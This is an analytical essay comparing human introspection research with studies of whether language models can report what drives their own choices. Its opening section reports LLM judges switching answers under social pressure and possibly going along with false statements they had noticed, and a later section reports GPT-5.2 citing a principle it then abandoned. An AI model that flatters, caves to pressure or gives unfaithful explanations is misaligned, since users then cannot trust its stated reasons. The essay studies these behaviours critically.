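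In another condition, Wu had the models initially give only the letter of their choice, so they had no earlier reasoning to refer to when they received the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", but this was the result for one model. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. Six models still corrected the false statement almost every time.

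Wu concludes that some models detect a false statement by comparing it with their earlier text, while others reread the original responses. The first explanation seems right for models like DeepSeek-R1, which apparently relied on a paragraph arguing for the other response. But the letter of the model's choice was still in the conversation and was enough to expose the false statement, so the models that kept correcting it may have checked only the letter, without rereading the responses. A researcher would have to remove the letter as well to test whether models can detect the false statement without any record of their choice. Even then, a model might object because it judged the pair again and reached the same answer.

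A model that accepted the statement may also have detected that it was false. Wu removed the thinking text of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The model may have identified the mistake there and still gone along with it in its reply, as some of the people at the computer did.

In the social pressure condition, the message correctly stated the model's choice, then said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Wu reports results for 13 models, because a coding error mixed up the two conditions for two other models. The median model switched to the other response 91.4 per cent of the time. So models that nearly always corrected a false record of their choice gave up that choice readily when someone disagreed with it.

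The message told the model what it had chosen, so this isn't choice blindness. Switching may not always be a fault either, because a judge has little reason to insist on its first answer when two responses are of similar quality. But someone who reads only the model's second explanation will see a case for the new choice and may not learn that the model had just argued for the other one. The annotators never faced this kind of pressure, so the study doesn't show whether people would have switched as often.

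## Judge against onlooker: a job applicant's file, and choices of homes and films

If someone explains his choice of a face by praising the smile of one he didn't choose, his explanation is clearly wrong. A correct explanation is harder to interpret, because he might have guessed it. Experimenters therefore use an observer control, in which onlookers guess what influenced the participants. If the onlookers' guesses are as accurate as the participants' reports, the results don't show that the participants had introspective access.

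Nisbett and Wilson take the argument from the psychologist Daryl Bem, who wrote in 1967 that if people's reports about themselves don't differ from onlookers' reports, there is no need to suppose that the self-reports draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge". This is a reason to prefer the simpler explanation, but it doesn't prove that people lack such knowledge. Two people can give the same report from different evidence, as when one knows that the soup is salty from tasting it and the other from having watched the cook.

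### Bystanders who denied the effect of company

Latané and Darley's 1970 book, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, contains an early use of onlookers. In many experiments, Latané and Darley found that the more people witness an emergency, the less likely any one of them is to help. In one experiment, participants overheard what sounded like someone in another room having an epileptic seizure. Latané and Darley asked their participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the other people present had influenced them, and participants kept saying no.

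They also described the experiments to people who hadn't taken part and asked how they and others would behave, alone and in company. These onlookers agreed that company would make no difference, which was the same mistake the participants had made.

Nisbett and Wilson saw the same pattern in their own studies. In the experiment with "ocean-moon" and "Tide", they asked onlookers how likely each word pair was to prompt its target word. The onlookers' guesses tended to agree with the students' reports about which pairs had influenced them, but neither matched the pairs' actual effects. If anything, both groups gave slightly more credit to the pairs that had less effect.

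Two people who give the same wrong answer probably got it from the same source, whereas two who give the same right answer may each have worked it out. The shared source of a mistake could be general beliefs about what influences people, but it could also be wishful thinking. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants and onlookers may both badly want to deny that something as trivial as the number of people present decides whether they help someone in distress. A bystander could then have known exactly why he didn't help, and his denial would still have matched the onlookers'.

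*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* argues in general terms that similarity between participants' and onlookers' answers is a confounded test of access. One possible confound is a shared motive. Another could be a description that hints at what the experimenter expects, which would steer both groups the same way. So the onlooker studies show that people's denials were no better informed than a stranger's guess, but they don't show why. As with the jackets, they also don't show which denials were false.

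### The applicant's file

Nisbett and Bellows designed an experiment in which people should report some influences correctly and others incorrectly. Nisbett and Wilson give its results. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, which included a letter of recommendation and a detailed account of her interview. The researchers varied five facts independently:

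- the file made clear that she was physically attractive, or didn't mention her looks
- it described superb academic credentials, or didn't mention any
- it reported that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or didn't
- it reported that she had been in a serious car accident, or didn't
- the reader expected to meet her, or to meet a different applicant

Each reader judged how much she liked the applicant, how sympathetic the applicant would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was, and how flexible she would be in dealing with those problems. The reader then said how the facts had influenced each judgment. Onlookers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect how much they liked that person.

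The researchers calculated the true average effect of each fact by comparing readers who had seen it with readers who hadn't, then correlated these effects with the average reports. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reports matched the pattern of effects perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated to it.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Onlookers' guesses and true effects | Readers' reports and onlookers' guesses |
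|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | about the same as readers | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | about the same as readers | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | about the same as readers | 0.89 |

Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this. Everyone knows what kinds of facts should affect a judgment of intelligence, so a reader who relies on that knowledge will be right. It is less obvious what makes people seem likeable or flexible, and the researchers had picked some influences because those influences were implausible. Earlier work had shown, for example, that people give better ratings to someone they expect to meet.

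Because of the intelligence result, Nisbett and Wilson insist that a report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the onlookers' guesses. But with the onlookers at 0.98, readers had almost no room to do better, so even readers with perfect introspective access would have looked like good guessers. The other three judgments test access better because they left readers plenty of room to do better than the onlookers, though the readers didn't.

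Each correlation rests on only five facts, however, so one of them can make a large difference. If the credentials raised ratings of intelligence a great deal and the other four facts had almost no effect, anyone who reported this would get a correlation close to 1 by being right about one obvious effect. One surprising effect, such as that of expecting to meet the applicant, could also sharply lower the correlation for reports that were otherwise accurate.

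### What the averages hide

Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more, because she seems human, and the other half like her one point less, because she seems careless. Suppose also that every reader reports her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect are then both zero. An onlooker who says that spilling coffee makes no difference is wrong about every reader, but her answer matches both averages exactly.

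Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that tests of this kind were inappropriate for the question. They obtained the data and compared each reader's judgments with her own reports. According to *In Search of Introspection*, MacCoun's 1983 thesis reviewing the dispute, readers who said that a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings for that item. MacCoun calls the correlations small but significant, while Smith and Miller call them clear evidence of access.

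That seems too strong. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody knows how a given reader would have rated the applicant without the coffee. If her rating was above average, the coffee may have raised it, or she may like most people. A reader who has just given a high rating may also infer that the facts in the file counted in the applicant's favour, much as people in the pain trial could have compared their ratings with the number on the wheel. An onlooker who saw the rating could infer the same. The reanalysis does show that individual reports contained some information that was lost in the averages, so the near-zero correlations in the table can't establish that individual readers had no insight.

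Smith and Miller also complain that the theory can't be falsified, because it can explain a wrong report by a lack of access and a right one by a good causal theory. The observer control answers much of this complaint, because the theory implies that people shouldn't explain their judgments more accurately than well-informed observers who share their background. Testing this requires many judgments from each person, so that a researcher can work out what influenced them.

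### Many judgments from each person

Another reason to collect many judgments comes from critics, who argued that a reader can't be expected to notice how a fact affects her ratings if she has seen the file only with it or only without it. Even the experimenter can tell only by comparing the two groups. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, mocks psychologists who conclude that people don't understand their own behaviour because those people fail to identify the manipulated variable.

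According to MacCoun, Nisbett and Ross replied in 1980 that people in everyday life also see only one version. We meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never the same teacher in both versions. They added that people who make many judgments can learn about themselves by watching their own answers, so an accurate report would no longer be evidence of introspection. The second point is fair, but researchers can allow for it by letting the onlookers see those answers too.

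MacCoun describes several studies that collected many judgments from each person, with conflicting results. In 1981, Wright and Rip had 140 high school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges that differed on five features. Each person then rated how desirable each feature had been in their own rankings and in those of the other two family members. People described their own preferences more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives had done the same task and had known them for years. In 1980, White had people rate how much they liked a series of imaginary people. Those who reported their reasons immediately were more accurate about three of the traits than those who reported a week later. General beliefs about what makes people likeable shouldn't fade in a week, so this suggests the immediate reports drew partly on memory.

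In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, they said how much each had mattered. Their answers differed greatly from the weights the researchers calculated from the diaries, but were almost identical to the answers onlookers gave. Diaries can't establish causes, but Wilson, Laser and Stone got a similar result in 1982 when they asked only what predicted mood.

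MacCoun finds no obvious reason for the conflict. One possible reason is that a student ranking colleges can see their features and decide which ones matter. A woman has no such list of the day's influences on her mood, and she can't decide how much its being Monday will affect her.

Older research on experts had also compared reported with actual influences. Experts such as clinical psychologists making diagnoses from test scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares, said how heavily they had relied on each piece of information. A review from 1971 found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all the studies nevertheless showed at least some agreement, which they attributed to training. A stockbroker learns how much weight to give a firm's earnings, and he can repeat that rule whether or not he can observe himself following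 it.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore asked for "causal theory controls". A researcher could ask the stockbroker for his weights before he sees any shares, ask him what weights a neighbouring stockbroker uses, or ask what he was taught. The weights he reports after judging the shares would suggest awareness only if they were more accurate than these answers. Nisbett and Wilson expected little or no extra accuracy.

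### A hundred choices over nine attributes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this kind, and researchers have since given language models much the same task. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that described both on nine attributes, in random order. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, described by users' ratings of qualities such as plot and dialogue, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

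Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask about it. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined the attributes.

To mark these reports, the researchers needed each person's decision weights, meaning how much each attribute counted in the choices. Their basic model adds up an option's attributes, each multiplied by its weight:

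*value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉*

Here *x* is the option's position on an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight, from −1 to 1. People don't always take the option with the higher value, so the model makes that choice more likely without making it certain:

*probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(value of A − value of B)))*

The larger *β* is, the more consistently the person follows the values. If A is worth 0.16 more than B and *β* is 5, the person will choose A about 69 per cent of the time.

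Many people use simpler methods. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: considering only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The third can be combined with either of the others, so there are six possible methods, including the basic one with no shortcuts.

An invented example shows how a person's choices can reveal their method of choosing. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. The person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20.

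| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Likelier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts | 0.72 | 0.56 | A |
| Only which home is better on each attribute | 0.75 | 0.20 | A, more strongly |
| Size alone | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Equal weights | 1.10 | 1.40 | B |

A single choice reveals little about which method a person used, but over 100 choices the methods produce different patterns. A program estimated how well each method explained a person's choices, penalising methods flexible enough to fit almost any set of choices. The researchers tested the program on simulated decision-makers whose methods and weights they knew. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80 per cent of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

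### How well people knew their weights

For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones, then averaged these correlations across people.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
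| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average gap between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Named the fully correct method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes, but only 15 per cent of those choosing films, relied on a single attribute. They could get a correlation close to 1 just by naming it. But the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left these people out, so simple strategies don't explain most of the accuracy. Knowing which attributes they ignored doesn't explain most of it either, because people's correlations stayed high among the attributes that counted most. These correlations also avoid the problem with the applicant's file, because each one compares a person with herself.

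The researchers call their figures lower bounds. People may change their minds halfway through or care about a garden only if the house is small, and a model that leaves this out will usually make honest reports look less accurate. However, the researchers recruited 300 people for each study and analysed between 235 and 251, leaving out those who failed comprehension questions, paid little attention or gave incoherent answers about which way an attribute had counted. There are good reasons for these exclusions, but they could push the figures up, because some of the people left out may have been the worst at reporting on themselves.

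Participants identified their own method about as often as a fixed answer would have. They were right about 39 per cent of the time on average, while answering "no shortcuts" for everyone would have been right 40 per cent of the time, because that is the share of people across the studies who used none. Participants did two to three times as well as chance, but the researchers set chance at one in six because there were six methods, and the methods weren't equally common. There is better evidence that people knew something about their own method. Those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't, whereas a fixed answer would be the same for both groups.

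Individuals' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. A correlation over nine attributes is noisy, so some of this spread must be luck. None of the measures the researchers tried, which included tests of attention and reasoning, experience of choosing homes or films, and questionnaires about introspection, reliably predicted who would be accurate. People who feel they understand their own choices may well describe them no better than people who don't.

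### Paid observers

Most tenants probably want much the same things, so a mean correlation of 0.80 could arise even if people didn't know how they themselves had chosen. Morris and colleagues therefore recruited new participants as observers and paired each with one of the original participants, whom they call deciders. The observer saw the same 100 pairs, waited the same seven seconds, learned what the decider had chosen and clicked the same button. The observer then answered the same questions about the decider's weights and method. Observers, unlike deciders, received a bonus that rose with the accuracy of their answers.

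This comparison is much tougher than the one in the applicant study, whose onlookers had only a summary of each fact. These observers could use general beliefs about what people want in a home and also infer the decider's preferences from her choices. If deciders were relying only on these two sources, the observers should have matched them.

The observers' mean correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the deciders'. The deciders' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Still, strangers who had watched someone choose among homes could describe that person's weights fairly well, so a good part of the deciders' 0.80 correlation for homes doesn't require introspection.

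The deciders' advantage in naming the method was smaller. They were 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to name it correctly, a difference of between 7 and 12 percentage points. Differences this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made. On another measure of method, the difference for films was too small to rule out chance. The case for privileged knowledge is therefore much stronger for weights than for methods.

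The deciders' advantage also depends on how good the observers are. A computer given the same 100 choices recovers the weights far better than a person watching them, which is why the researchers could use it to mark everyone's answers. So the results show that deciders knew more than an ordinary person could work out by watching, not that they knew things their choices failed to reveal. Since deciders are ordinary people too, they probably weren't just watching themselves.

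### What the deciders knew

Someone choosing a home might explain her choice more accurately than an observer could, even without introspecting. She may remember flats she has rented, or believe that she is the kind of person who would hate a small home, like the man who knows he hates being slapped on the back. Nisbett and Wilson thought such cases were rare.

Morris and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films should have had better theories about themselves, but their reports were no more accurate. Observers who were demographically similar to their deciders should have shared more of their theories, but similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in observers' accuracy. Choosing from a table of nine attributes also isn't much like choosing a real flat, so memories of past choices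 may not have helped.

The demographic test is crude. Two women of the same age and background may want different homes because one practises the trumpet. Experience is a poor measure too, since someone who has never rented a home can still know that traffic noise keeps her awake.

The study lacks one of the controls that Nisbett and Wilson asked for in 1977, which is to ask the deciders for their weights before they make any choices. If their answers beforehand had been just as accurate, the later reports could have come from knowing what they wanted, not how they chose. If the later reports had been more accurate, the deciders must have learned something from choosing, and the observers' results would then suggest that the deciders learned more than an observer could by watching. Morris and colleagues say that their data don't definitively rule out explanations that don't involve introspection.

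A decider may also have settled on a rule, such as taking the bigger home, and followed it 100 times. She would know the rule because she had adopted it. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that they always accepted that people know their own intentions and evaluations, and that a decision weight is little more than an evaluation expressed as a number. They could then keep their claim about processes, but they would concede much of what people usually want to know when they ask someone why she chose a home. If she says that size mattered more than the kitchen, these results give a good reason to believe her, at least about choices laid out as clearly as these were.

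### What decision scientists expected

Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists who hadn't heard of them, and asked how accurate participants would be. The experts had PhDs or were working towards them, and they were told that participants had been instructed to attend to how they chose. On average, the experts predicted a mean correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights; the actual figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three experts guessed 0.80, and none guessed higher. Senior faculty gave the lowest guesses, averaging 0.32.

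The experts underestimated how well people know what matters to them, but they weren't pessimistic about self-knowledge in general. On average, they guessed that 36 per cent of participants would name the correct method, which was almost exactly right.

The forecasts are evidence of what the field expected. They don't show whether the participants' accuracy came from introspection, and the experts weren't asked how well observers would do. But if psychologists have taught for decades that people don't know why they choose as they do, a gap this large suggests that they have applied the lesson too widely.

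### Why the stockings survive

These results don't refute the stocking study. The nine attributes were on the screen at every choice, they were relevant to what the participants were choosing, and anyone would accept them as reasons. Position on a table was neither relevant nor a plausible reason. Nisbett and Wilson's account of a priori causal theories predicts accurate reports for the attributes and inaccurate ones for position. But it doesn't predict that deciders would be more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, and the new results cast doubt on the 1977 position on this point.

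The instruction to pay attention is another difference, since the shoppers weren't given one. It's unclear how much it helped. In MacCoun's own experiment, people rated 32 others from lists of traits. Some thought aloud, some were told to attend carefully, and some had no special instructions. Their reports were more accurate than chance, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between these conditions. One thesis can't settle the matter, and a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

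The home and film studies did involve position, because one option was always on the left and the other on the right. Morris and colleagues treated it as a nuisance, so they randomised the sides and excluded anyone who chose the same side on more than 80 per cent of trials. Someone who took the right-hand home whenever two seemed about equal would have stayed in the analysis. She could have reported all nine weights perfectly without being asked whether position also influenced her choices.

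Morris and colleagues propose an experiment on such an influence. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, in ways that would be hard to guess beforehand. A researcher could add one of these cues to some people's choices and test whether they can say how it changed their weights. If they could do this when observers could not, general beliefs would be a poor explanation of their accuracy.

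## Can a language model report what drives its own decisions?

People who chose among imaginary homes could say fairly accurately how much each attribute had counted, and did so better than paid observers who had seen all their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar task. Adam Morris, who led the human study, also worked on this one. The task asks the model directly what counted, whereas a hint test looks at what a model happens to mention while it answers.

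### Shopping as Macbeth

The researchers needed preferences that nobody could guess from common sense, so they invented 100 agents and gave them random ones. For example, Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed on the same five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. Every attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He chose the flat with the higher weighted total.

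The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each agent. These examples never stated the agents' weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent, which the researchers used to estimate the model's weights. The estimated weights correlated with the agents' random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned most of the agents' preferences.

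To collect the self-reports, the researchers told the model to imagine that it was Macbeth, showed it two flats and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They instructed it not to state its choice. Each request started a new conversation, so the model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
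|---|---|---|
| Installed preferences, guessed by the untuned model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Installed preferences, reported by the tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Original preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is much like the "causal theory control" that Nisbett and Wilson asked for. It shows that general beliefs about flats and refrigerators gave a model almost no help in producing accurate reports. The tuned models must therefore have based their reports on something they had learned from the choices.

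To improve the reports, the researchers fine-tuned each model again, this time on the correct weights for half of the agents, and tested it on the other half. Then they swapped the halves.

The last two rows come from 100 new agents who did not appear in the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The models relied on tastes they already associated with the character. These results are harder to interpret because common sense could supply both the choice and the report. A model might pick the cheaper cereal because Valjean is poor, and say that price mattered for the same reason. The researchers did not ask a second model to guess these weights.

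Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how to use the scale. The model had to report "how heavily" it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, but the prompt included no explanation of what a negative number meant. A model that strongly preferred the cheaper cereal might reasonably have given price a weight of 80, when the marking scheme required −80. The training examples would have taught it the convention.

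### Why 0.75 is not nearly 0.80

Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found for people is about 0.80, and conclude that models can report their weights with similar accuracy. But the human and model correlations were calculated differently. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across nine attributes, then averaged them. Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation from all 500 pairs of numbers, five for each of the 100 agents.

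Plunkett and colleagues give only a correlation pooled across agents, which can hide mistakes. Suppose Macbeth's weights for three attributes are 10, 20 and 30, and the model reports 30, 20 and 10. Thor's are 80, 90 and 100, and it reports 100, 90 and 80. The model has ranked the attributes backwards for both agents, so each agent's correlation is −1, but the pooled correlation is 0.90. The study's weights were random and centred on zero, so the agents shouldn't have differed this much, and pooling may have given a similar result to calculating each agent's correlation separately.

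Reports can also correlate highly with the weights without showing how much each attribute matters. If a model reported 50 for every attribute Macbeth likes and −50 for every one he dislikes, and the weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, the correlation would be 0.87. If the model got the direction right for only about four attributes in five, the correlation would still be 0.54. Someone choosing a home probably knows already that she prefers a good kitchen to a bad one, so her score depends more on knowing how much she cares.

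Installing the preferences also makes it harder to distinguish a decider from an observer. The tuned model had learned about Macbeth from 50 of his choices. An actor who had studied the same 50 choices could choose flats as Macbeth would and describe Macbeth's tastes, but the description would draw on knowledge about Macbeth rather than self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether their models introspect. The fine-tuning might have instilled both the preference weights and a tendency to report them.

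### Another model as the observer

For a language model, the closest thing to a human onlooker is another model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own replies. For example, a model might have to give the second letter of what it would write to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples about its own replies, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples about the first model's replies. Both then predicted how the first model would respond to kinds of prompt that were not in the training. Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, at 49.4 per cent compared with 36.6 per cent. More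 examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from a Claude model, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. So it wasn't only repeating what it had learned about its earlier behaviour.

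This is good evidence that a model can have an advantage over an outsider in predicting what it will say. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its reply internally and then read off the second letter. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, that would be knowledge of a result, and they never denied that people have such knowledge, since someone can know which pair of stockings she would pick and still be wrong about why.

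One of the study's less successful tests comes closer to measuring whether a model knows why it answers as it does. The researchers trained models to predict whether pressure, such as the question "Are you sure?", would change their answers. This was the study's closest match to the question in a hint test, and Llama did no better at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o did at predicting Llama's. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent, where guessing would have given 50 per cent.

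### Near-twins

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict its own behavior better than the other model could simply because of those differences. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with very similar ones. The 21 openly available models it tested included versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values.

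They measured each model's preference between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways. The direct measure came from the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences:

*preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)*

For the other measure, they asked the model which of two sentences was better English. They checked whether one model's answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched another model's, after allowing for how similar the two models were.

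A model's answers did not predict its own probabilities any better than they predicted those of a similar model. On 294 pairs of sentences about which the models or methods disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never rose above 0.25, even within a single model. Similar models predicted each other slightly better than dissimilar ones. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result.

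If two models assign almost identical probabilities, even one with perfect access to its own probabilities would predict itself only slightly better than it predicted the other. But such a model's predictions would also have correlated highly with its own probabilities, and none of these models' predictions did.

The question Song and colleagues asked may be a bigger problem, because "Which is the better English sentence?" doesn't ask the model about itself. Linguists treat people's answers to such questions as introspective, but someone who calls a sentence ungrammatical isn't predicting that she will never say it. Binder and colleagues asked models about their own replies and trained them to answer, whereas Song and colleagues did neither. A study could show which difference matters by putting Binder and colleagues' questions to the nearly identical models that Song and colleagues used.

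*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which shares authors with the near-twin study, makes a related argument about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The question is whether a second model that reads the same output can judge the setting as well as the model that wrote it. For example, a high temperature might produce an odd sentence about elephants, and the model might read that sentence and correctly report that its temperature was high. The setting would have caused the report, but any other reader could have drawn the same conclusion.

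Outside observers have been central to published experiments on model introspection since 2024. A forum post in August 2026 complained that the research had dropped Nisbett and Wilson's observer, but its writer had surveyed only the posts that one forum filed under introspection. The complaint does fit the Macbeth study, which lacked an observer of the kind Morris and colleagues used. Researchers could add one by showing another model the tuned GPT-4o's choices and asking it to estimate the weights behind them.

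### Does an explanation help anyone predict the model?

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps an observer predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. An observer who believes the explanation should expect a different answer for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five models, including some of the 18, saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it.

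The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a score of 30 per cent. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions less accurate.

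The 18 models scored between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. A score of 100 per cent wasn't attainable, because models aren't perfectly consistent. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the model's own explanations.

Some explanations were badly misleading. In the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues list the rate, all five predictors were wrong in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. The principle could justify driving on, but it can't have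 decided the first case if the model abandoned it in the second.

The scores so far don't show that a model has special knowledge of itself, because any sensible explanation might help. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The last column is the second score divided by the first.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations | Other family's gain as a share of its own |
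|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |

Models' own explanations were consistently more helpful than those from other models, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But another model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so these explanations seem to be useful mostly because they explain well why any capable model would give that answer.

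Even the remaining tenth may not require self-knowledge. The substitute explanations always came from another model family, so the study can't rule out the near-twin objection. GPT-5.2 and a smaller GPT-5 model may share habits of judgment that a Claude model lacks, and the smaller model might then explain GPT-5.2's answer as well as GPT-5.2 does. The models that wrote the substitute explanations had also seen only one answer, whereas Morris and colleagues' observers had seen 100 choices. With that much evidence, a model might have explained the answer as well as the model that gave it.

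Some of the models could also use reasoning text they had written before explaining themselves. The Gemma 3 models produced no such text and still had an advantage, but theirs was the smallest of the five.

### True reports, and reports that arise because they are true

A model's report about itself can be accurate without being grounded, that is, without depending on the fact it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. To test for grounding, a researcher has to change the fact and see whether the report changes too.

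Lindsey did this by concept injection. He recorded the model's internal activity for a word such as "dust", added that pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted only cases in which the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. He warns that anything else a model says about the experience may be confabulated.

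Other models have done worse on a related test. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight openly available models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guesses. Yet a simple statistical classifier could detect the change from the internal activity of the two models reported in detail, with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly. The eight models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, so the two results don't conflict.

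A model that notices an injected thought about dust may still be unable to explain a decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reused the example of Macbeth choosing between flats to test whether reports about preferences are grounded. They fine-tuned openly available models, whose internal workings they could inspect, on choices by 100 agents with random weights.

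The models learned to make the agents' choices before they could accurately report the preferences behind them. In a copy of Qwen3-32B saved early in training, the weights behind its choices correlated with the agents' weights at 0.82, but with the weights it reported at only 0.25. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report. A model can therefore act on a preference without being able to state it. These correlations are averages across agents, which makes them a little more like the human figures. But the researchers had picked this training run from 15, partly because its reports were accurate. With their original settings, only the largest Qwen3 model showed signs of learning to report the new preferences, and two smaller ones tended to report the opposite of the truth.

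Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

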